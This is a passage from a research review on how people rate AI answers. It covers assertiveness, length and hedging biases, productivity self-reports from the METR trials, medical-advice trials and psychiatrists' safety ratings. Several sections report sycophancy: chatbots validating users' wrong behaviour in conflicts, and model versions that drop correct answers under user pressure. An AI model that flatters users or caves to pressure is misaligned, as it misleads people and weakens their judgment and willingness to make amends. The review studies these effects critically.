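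Raters also missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones even when they needed no outside source to spot them. To see whether an answer misrepresents the prompt, a rater only has to compare two texts on the screen, so better access to search would not have solved this problem. The authors found this fault in 14.6% of the cautious answers and 19.3% of the assertive ones, while the crowd raters found it in 8.5% and 2.6%.

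The main weakness is that the authors served as the experts. They knew what they expected to find, and the style of an answer is obvious. Being stricter than the crowd would explain why they found more errors everywhere, but the reversed order would require them to be especially strict with assertive answers.

The numbers are also small. The authors' percentages are consistent with 14 faulty answers out of 57 assertive ones, 12 out of 59 unmodified ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones. The assertive group had only two more faulty answers than the unmodified group, and even the difference between the assertive and cautious groups could be chance. The crowd marked factual errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, which is harder to attribute to chance, and the authors' check gave no evidence that the cautious answers were less accurate.

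The instructions changed more than the tone of the answers. Cautious answers were often shorter, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Excluding refusals makes the comparison fairer in one way, but the remaining cautious answers may have been to easier prompts.

### Assertiveness, facts and overall ratings

Assertiveness correlated with overall ratings at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These correlations do not show causation. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or they may see a good answer as assertive because it is complete and clear. The hidden instructions provide some causal evidence, since answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher and those written under the cautious one scored lowest. But a model that acts as if it doesn't know the topic will probably leave out useful details, and raters could reasonably mark it down for that.

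In the first experiment, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. The raters who gave these overall scores may not care much about facts, or they may not have noticed the errors, as nobody had told them to check. The crowdworkers who marked the errors may also have mislabelled some answers. The researchers used these labels to predict the overall ratings in a regression, and random mistakes in a predictor usually make its effect look smaller than it is. Refusals are easy to spot, so their estimated effect would shrink less.

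A side result supports the idea that attention matters, since looking for faults apparently made people weigh them more. The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall ratings afterwards, and for almost every kind of error, these ratings followed the errors more closely than the separate group's did.

Harmful content had no measurable weight in the overall ratings, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. The experiment therefore can't show how much raters would have cared about it.

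### Answers to the wrong question

The distractor test, which showed signs of a halo effect, began as an attention check. Hosking and colleagues showed raters two answers by the same model under one prompt, but one of the answers had been written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so most of them were clearly reading the answers.

Raters did not mark the misplaced answers down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although the facts and internal logic had not changed. The instructions had covered this case, with an example of a correct but irrelevant response that should pass on factual accuracy.

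The researchers suspect that first impressions are to blame, but some of the marks for factual errors may have a simpler cause. Many prompts asked for a summary of a news article, and a rater who sees a summary of a different story may call it false because it does not match the article in the prompt. Such a misunderstanding of the item would explain the marks for self-contradiction less well, because a rater can find contradictions without looking at the prompt.

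### Length and expressed uncertainty

Multiple-choice questions allow a tighter test because researchers can change the explanation while keeping the answer fixed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. Participants in both groups read the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most were not experts and had no sources to consult, so their estimates show how much an answer's wording alone conveys.

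The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, meaning the probability a model assigned to its answer being right. Users do not normally see this number. They measured two gaps:

- The calibration gap concerns whether stated probabilities match results. If someone says 80% for many answers, about 80% of them should be right.
- The discrimination gap concerns whether right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Its measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

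With the models' ordinary explanations, people told right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models. The models' internal confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. It therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

People were also poorly calibrated, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. For GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better calibrated than the rest. Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers picked to cover the full range of model confidence. As a result, the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, so someone who knew roughly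 how well these models usually perform would have overestimated them. The choice of questions cannot explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because believing that a model is generally good does not stop anyone from doing so.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, regardless of the model's actual confidence.

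People were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and least confident when it came with none. On these questions, length was almost purely a style effect, because it raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]," and the statistical evidence moderately favored no difference.

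The wording of uncertainty also had a strong effect. People believed "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less, and "I am not sure" answers least. The crowd in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues was similarly suspicious of cautious answers. Whether this suspicion is a mistake depends on the model. Raters who distrust hedged answers will be right more often if the model hedges mainly when its answers are doubtful, but they are reacting to a style if a hidden instruction or a training process determines how often it hedges.

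Steyvers and colleagues used existing data to simulate what would happen if the wording of explanations always matched the model's confidence. They kept only participants' estimates for cases where the two happened to match, such as explanations worded as "not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, no group actually saw a series of matched explanations. People who did might come to trust the hedges more after finding them reliable, or begin to ignore them.

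The gain also came entirely from the model. On the multiple-choice questions, participants saw the model's answer and then chose their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of them. Matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate. If raters judge accuracy better only because the wording conveys the model's confidence, a developer could get the same information more cheaply from the model's probabilities.

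Longer answers also tend to win preference comparisons. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, people were slightly more likely to choose the longer of two answers, and the preference grew with the difference in length, up to about 100 words. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that overall ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. Neither result controls for truthfulness, so some of the longer answers may have been better.

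*Style Over Substance* (2023) tested how judges rate answers with planted factual errors. Crowdworkers ranked the standard correct answers highest but gave the versions with factual errors similar scores, which suggests that many did not check the facts. Experts checked more, though imperfectly, and favored long answers less. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave answers with several minor errors an Elo score of 1,206 and correct but short answers 1,096. On the Elo scale, which works much like the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means that the faulty answer would win about 65% of the time.

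### Answers that agree with the user

An answer can also please users by taking their side. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model agrees with, flatters or validates users excessively. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it was sycophantic. Most experiments on sycophancy use requests for personal advice, which usually have no established correct answer. These experiments can show that agreement raises ratings, but it is harder to determine how much of the increase is justified.

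*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their imagined behavior.

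The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its approving replies to give the opposite verdict, using the Reddit users' arguments but keeping its original style, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This design is the reverse of the assertiveness experiment, because the verdict changes while the style stays similar.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

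Participants rated the approving replies higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined conflicts and by 0.46 for the real ones. They also trusted the approving source more and were more willing to use it again. One of the two trust scores combined several items, including whether the model "is truthful," so approval raised a score that partly measures perceived truthfulness.

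Participants who read or received approving replies also rated their own behavior as more right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1.0 in the real ones. They were less willing to apologize or make amends. When asked to write a message to the other person in the conflict, participants apologized or admitted fault in 50% of messages after an approving reply and 75% after a disapproving one.

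Few participants seem to have noticed the bias. Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the approving chatbot as "objective," "fair" or "honest," and they report in the earlier version that such remarks were about equally common for both chatbots. Asking raters to score objectivity separately may therefore fail to detect flattery.

One variation compared warm, informal replies with machine-like ones. Warmth had no detectable effect on quality ratings or on how right participants thought they themselves were, so a reply's verdict mattered more than its friendliness. In a second variation, participants read identical replies but believed that either a person or an AI had written them. They rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality, but the replies affected their view of the conflict just as much when they believed an AI had written them.

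### Rewarding flattery or punishing disagreement

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral replies as implicit approval. Their results therefore do not show whether raters reward flattery or punish criticism. If raters reward flattery, a model can keep raising its ratings by flattering more, whereas if they mainly punish criticism, it will be rated lower for correcting people but no higher for becoming more and more effusive.

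In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this with a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. They assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the model. Three versions were instructed to be mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, or objective, which meant putting accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The fourth had no such instruction.

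Participants liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the default version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default, which suggests that participants penalized disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery. However, the default version was already quite agreeable. On one test with two options per question, it chose the option that matched the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, while a model unaffected by the user's opinion would be expected to do so about 50% of the time.

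The researchers also measured how often each version ended up with the right answer when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Without such pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in, with almost no effect on how much it knew.

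The version that was most accurate under pressure therefore got the lowest ratings, but people were not choosing between true and false answers. They discussed opinions, and accuracy was measured in a separate test that they never saw. The objective version may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, so they say they cannot tell whether people disliked its tone or its lack of agreement.

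The higher ratings were not matched by better results in a second task, in which 198 other people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Another language model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. The emails were simple, and the writers improved them by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, which left little room for a difference.

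Strong flattery can lower ratings. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to conflicts in personal relationships and at work at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic." About 1,000 people each rated several replies. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest for work conflicts. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but it rose again at the highest level for relationship conflicts.

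These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues instructed their approving chatbot to be polite and empathetic, and it approved of users about as often as commercial models do. That probably places it nearer the middle of Yu and Rau's scale than the top, where replies glorify the user. In both studies, moving from criticism to moderate support raises ratings. Naveed and Fain's null result is consistent with this pattern, since their default version may already have been close to the level of support that gets the highest ratings.

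The form may also have contributed to the fall. Yu and Rau's participants had to say whether each reply's praise felt exaggerated and whether the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear." People who have just answered such questions are more likely to hold flattery against a reply, much as checking for errors made crowdworkers give errors more weight. Seeing replies with different levels of flattery side by side would have a similar effect. A user who talks to one chatbot about her own quarrel doesn't answer these questions or see other replies for comparison.

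### Warning people about flattery

If raters overlook flattery, a developer could try warning them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same flattering chatbot. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout: a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, the same label with a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or both of these with a further warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

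The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two warnings about flattery slightly lowered trust and perceived objectivity, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and the stronger warning also lowered quality ratings by 0.14. Participants who saw a warning felt just as understood and validated as those who did not, and their views of who was right and whether to make amends did not change significantly.

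The last result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Before the study, the researchers decided to call an effect negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For how right people thought they were, the data are still consistent with improvements of 0.19 and 0.20 with the two flattery warnings, so a small benefit remains possible. For willingness to make amends, only the stronger of the two warnings meets the standard.

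The risk in rating tasks is that a warning makes scores more critical but barely changes raters' judgment. A rater who has read that a chatbot flatters people may take a fraction of a point off its trust score and still believe what it told her.

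## Felt usefulness compared with measured results

To find out whether an AI system helped people, researchers give them a task, measure how well or how fast they do it, ask them how much the system helped, and compare their answers with the measurements.

If people overestimate every system's usefulness equally, their ratings still rank the systems correctly, but a developer cannot tell from them whether the best system is worth paying for. Ratings that are right on average but unrelated to what each person achieved are a poor guide to which system helps more.

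### What people expected of the model

Ratings may also depend on what people have heard about a model before they use it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 crowdworkers in the United States. Each used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. First, they saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of participants read about the model they were about to use, a third read about a stronger model from the same family (overselling theirs), and a third read about a weaker one (underselling theirs).

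Participants then did three tasks with the model. They tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a combined five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale. GPT-5 scored the quality of their finished work.

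The landing page affected ratings before participants had typed a prompt. Those whose page oversold the model rated it 4.21 for usefulness and ease of use and 5.46 for intelligence, compared with 3.96 and 4.79 among those whose page undersold it. After the three tasks, the first group had lowered its ratings and the second had raised them, so people learned from using the model. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. However, they describe statistical tests for the gap before use and the size of the change, not for the gap that remained.

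Each step up in the model's actual tier raised the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up from undersold to matched to oversold raised it by 0.14, which could easily be chance. The description did change how people worked on the acronyms. Undersold participants built on the model's suggestions more often, while oversold participants sent more and shorter messages and submitted acronyms closer to the model's wording.

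The researchers then looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The table shows standardized effects, which here are the same as correlations.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

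Neither effect of quality was statistically significant. Based on the squared correlations, expectations accounted for 22% to 25% of the variation in the changes, and quality accounted for at most about 1%.

Part of this result is nearly true by definition, because someone who says a model exceeded her expectations is already saying that her opinion of it has risen. Confidence is a more informative predictor, but the researchers measured it partly by asking participants whether they believed they had succeeded at the task with the chatbot. It is therefore partly a measure of felt success, and its correlation with measured quality was only 0.21. People who felt they had done well thought better of the model, whether or not GPT-5 scored their work highly.

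The quality scores are noisy. Three people also scored 54 submissions for each task, and the scores of any two of them correlated at 0.298 on average. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average of all three at 0.301. Morabito and colleagues treat the two figures as equivalent, but an average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's. If a fourth person agreed with the three as much as they agreed with each other, that person's scores would correlate with their average at about 0.41, so GPT-5 was probably a somewhat worse judge than another person would have been. GPT-5 also agreed with people much less on work done with GPT models (0.179) than on work done with Claude models (0.483).

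Noise this large could hide a real link between measured quality and ratings. The agreement figures imply that GPT-5's scores correlate at about 0.40 with the combined verdict of many human raters. If so, the measured correlation of 0.11 for intelligence would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.27. The −0.01 for usefulness would stay near zero, but its uncertainty would grow by the same factor. The scores were not pure noise, since they distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. The experiment therefore shows that expectations and felt success affected ratings more than measured quality did, but not that quality had no effect.

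The tasks were creative, and everyone did them in the same order in a single session. The description had its clearest effect on the acronyms, which came last and were the most open-ended task, so either the order or the open-endedness could explain it. Participants also rated a model as a whole, under a name they had been given, so the result does not directly apply to leaderboards built on votes between single answers, particularly where voters don't know which model wrote each answer.

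### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of how AI affects the time software developers take to complete tasks. The trial was run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

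The trial measured the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 96 minutes with it by the developers' estimate, but 143 minutes by the measured result.

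The developers also recorded how long they spent on each task, and the measured times came from these records, so their impression of the AI's effect conflicted with their own data. The researchers checked a subset of the records against screen recordings, which covered much of the work.

The developers knew fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They misjudged the difference AI made, which is much harder to observe because a developer does each task only once and has to imagine how long it would have taken under the other condition.

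With AI, developers also spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Some said using AI took less effort. People may mistake easier work for faster work, although the researchers found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

Outside experts made the same mistake without using the tools. Economists predicted a 39% time saving, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. Because the bias was so widely shared, asking more people or more qualified people would not have corrected the developers' estimate.

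The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers were wrong to think they had saved 20% of their time. The slowdown itself is specific to the setting, in which experts used early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew well.

Those tools are now out of date. During 2025, many developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which do longer tasks on their own. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

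METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

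The 2025 trial is no longer a guide to how much AI speeds up programmers, but it is still evidence about self-reports. In early 2025, the developers felt 20% faster with AI but were slower. Those who returned for the later study were an estimated 18% faster, close to the speedup the whole group had felt the first time. A developer who answered "about 20% faster" both times would have been badly wrong at first and perhaps about right a year later, so a survey that collected only such answers would have missed the change.

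METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they matter little. For example, a researcher who hardly needs an interactive dashboard might still have AI build one because it takes an hour instead of a week.

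METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though their work may also differ. Seven respondents reported a gain of tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. METR could check public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but most of the surveys are more recent, so better tools could explain part of the difference. METR knew of only one study that had compared reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers.

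### Guessing one's own test score

When a test has an answer key, there is no dispute over what counts as a result. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. In the first study, 246 participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once per problem. On average, they answered 13.0 problems correctly but estimated that they had answered 16.5 correctly. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7.

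The second study, which had a group working without AI, does not support the claim that AI gives people an inflated view of their work. That study also promised participants a bonus for guessing their score accurately. The earlier result does look like evidence for the claim, and *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the research, presents it that way.

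| | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly the same amount, so the difference between their guesses (3.5 points) was close to the difference between their actual scores (3.6 points). Comparing the guesses therefore gave a nearly accurate estimate of the benefit of AI, even though each group's guesses were too high.

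Asking people to estimate the benefit themselves worked less well. In the first study, participants also guessed how many problems they would have solved without AI. Their average answer was 11.6, which implied that the model had gained them 4.9 points. The gain was about 3.5 points when compared with an earlier sample of 3,543 people, who averaged 9.5 on the same test without AI. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but the participants, like the developers, overestimated the benefit when asked about work they had not done.

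These results suggest a better way to collect self-reports. A company that wants to know whether an assistant helps could randomly give it to half its staff and ask everyone how well their work went, not how much the assistant helped. This method would still fail if the assistant changed how people judge their work, as flattering feedback might. The assistant apparently did not do so in this test, but one study with one model cannot establish that this is true in general.

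Participants were much worse at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first study, participants using GPT-4o had an average confidence of 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In the second study, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. Both values are little better than guessing and close to what Steyvers and colleagues found when people judged a model's answers.

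People who knew more about how AI works overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. However, Fernandes and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their knowledge, so some of these supposed experts may have been people who overestimate themselves in general.

### Good answers that do not help

An answer can be correct and still not help the person who asked. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared the medical knowledge in language models with what people achieved by using them, in a trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions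 a person should consider in each scenario.

Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73%. Participants who used the models included a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone gave the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

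Relevant information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Some participants added these later, but others never did. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

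A doctor who rated the models' answers to the full scenarios would have seen a relevant condition named in almost every answer. Even if those ratings were valid for medical accuracy, they would have been weak evidence of whether the models help patients. Simulated patients were not a good substitute for people either. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and it did well on different scenarios than people did.

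These data are from 2024, and current models may ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better. The participants were also acting out illnesses from written descriptions, while a real patient may know which symptom worries her most.

The result can also depend on when researchers measure it. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT improved students' mathematics performance by 48%, but students who had used it did 17% worse than a control group in later exams. A student who rates the chatbot after a practice session may be right that it helped with the exercises, but she may not realize that she could do worse in a later exam. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes students who had practiced with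 unrestricted access to a language model and did not recognize that they did worse in an exam without it.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students give high ratings to the features that undermine learning, such as immediate answers that save them from working something out. This is plausible, but the paper bases it on older research about how people judge their own learning, not on a comparison of AI tutor ratings with exam results.

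### Usefulness and truth

Evidence about ratings of usefulness is of little help in judging ratings of truth, because a false answer can achieve what the user wanted. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, the quality scores for job applications covered naturalness, professionalism, persuasiveness and writing, but not truth. One message with a perfect score included claims of $1.1 million in sales and a success rate that had risen from 22% to 33%. The job description contained no such figures, and the applicant, "J. Doe," was fictional. The message might well have won an interview, so a high rating for usefulness could be valid even though the claims had no basis.

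Judgments of time saved and judgments of truth also go wrong for different reasons. A developer estimating how much time AI saved has to imagine doing the same task without it, and she can't look up how long that would have taken. A rater can often look up whether a claim is true, so people who misjudge time saved may still judge truth well.

A rating of a whole session also doesn't show how people judged its parts. In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions, and that most reported making major changes to the code they kept. The developers were thus critical of individual outputs but still overestimated how much the tool had helped them overall.

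## Safety ratings by lay people and clinicians

Researchers can rarely observe whether a chatbot's answer harmed someone. Harm may come months later, when many other things could have caused it. In interviews for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), one psychiatrist who had rated chatbot answers said that telling someone they are "doing fine" may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Another said that the same answer might suit one patient and harm another. Raters therefore have to imagine who is reading, and different raters may imagine different people.

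Raters might still disagree about the safety of some responses even if they knew the consequences. A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm cannot give dangerous advice about it, but it may leave a person in crisis without help. Two clinicians could agree on how often each outcome occurs and still disagree about whether refusing is the better policy.

Clinicians also have a mixed record on similar judgments about patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which clinicians' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Expert safety ratings are therefore weaker gold labels than expert judgments of factual accuracy.

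### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 answers on eight items without knowing which model had written them. Each item had a scale from 1 to 5 (best), with a description of every point. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

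The table shows the intraclass correlations, along with the ceiling that each one sets on validity (its square root).

| Item | Reliability, one psychiatrist | Ceiling | Reliability, mean of three | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.29 | 0.223 | 0.47 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.40 | 0.366 | 0.60 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.43 | 0.406 | 0.64 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.45 | 0.434 | 0.66 |
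| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.45 | 0.435 | 0.66 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.51 | 0.507 | 0.71 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.52 | 0.532 | 0.73 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.54 | 0.556 | 0.75 |

Under a common guideline, reliability below 0.40 is poor, and no item reaches 0.40 with one rater. The two harm items are among the least reliable. A developer would need 18 psychiatrists per answer to reach a reliability of 0.80 on severity of harm, and 42 on boundaries, according to the standard formula for the effect of adding raters.

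The ceilings are too low for the common case in which a single psychiatrist rates every answer. This version of the intraclass correlation counts differences in strictness between raters as disagreement, but one rater's consistent strictness does not weaken the correlation between the ratings and the truth. Differences in strictness do weaken it when a company splits the answers among several raters, because an answer's score then depends on who rated it.

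The answers may also have been too similar for raters to distinguish reliably. On severity of harm, the three psychiatrists' average scores were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, fairly close to the top of the scale. When answers differ little in quality, an intraclass correlation can be low even if raters' scores are close together.

Jafari and colleagues emphasize that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On average, a rating differed from the mean for its answer by 0.598 points on suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on ADHD. The average difference on hallucinations was slightly larger than on suicidal thoughts, at 0.602. Seven of the ten answers with the widest disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm.

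These differences are modest. If two psychiatrists give an answer a 4 and the third gives it a 5, the average deviation is 0.44. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is 0.137 points on a five-point scale. A wider spread of scores also does not necessarily mean that the ratings are less reliable. If the answers about suicide varied more in quality than those about ADHD, the psychiatrists could have disagreed by more points on them and still distinguished good answers from bad ones equally well.

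### Principle or measurement error

Jafari and colleagues conclude from the interviews that the psychiatrists had three different clinical outlooks. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Rater B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the user close the chat. Rater C, who gave the lowest scores overall, stressed the user's culture and circumstances. The researchers argue that these are legitimate differences of principle, which neither better measurement nor a larger panel could resolve.

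The raters' explanations fit their scores best on the item about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Rater A averaged 3.82. In the interview, Rater C reported giving a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The form made this disagreement worse, however. Its description of a 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans," while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. An answer that has no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and recommends a doctor meets half of each description, so two raters who noticed the same things could give it a 2 and a 4. Separate questions about the disclaimer, the diagnosis and the referral would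 show whether the psychiatrists agreed on what the answer contained and differed only on whether it needed a disclaimer.

Jafari and colleagues also take the Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 on this item as a sign that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. But a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater distinguished between answers. They add that when Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But Rater C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so Rater C's scores varied little with Rater A's.

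The harm items fit the account of three outlooks poorly. On the printed form, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Rater C's averages were the highest of the three, at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. The researchers take these scores to mean that Rater C saw the most potential harm, in keeping with a strict outlook. But if Rater C followed the form, the psychiatrist who was strictest on most other items considered the answers the safest. If Rater C read the scale backwards, the scores might reflect a strict outlook, but they would contain a large measurement error.

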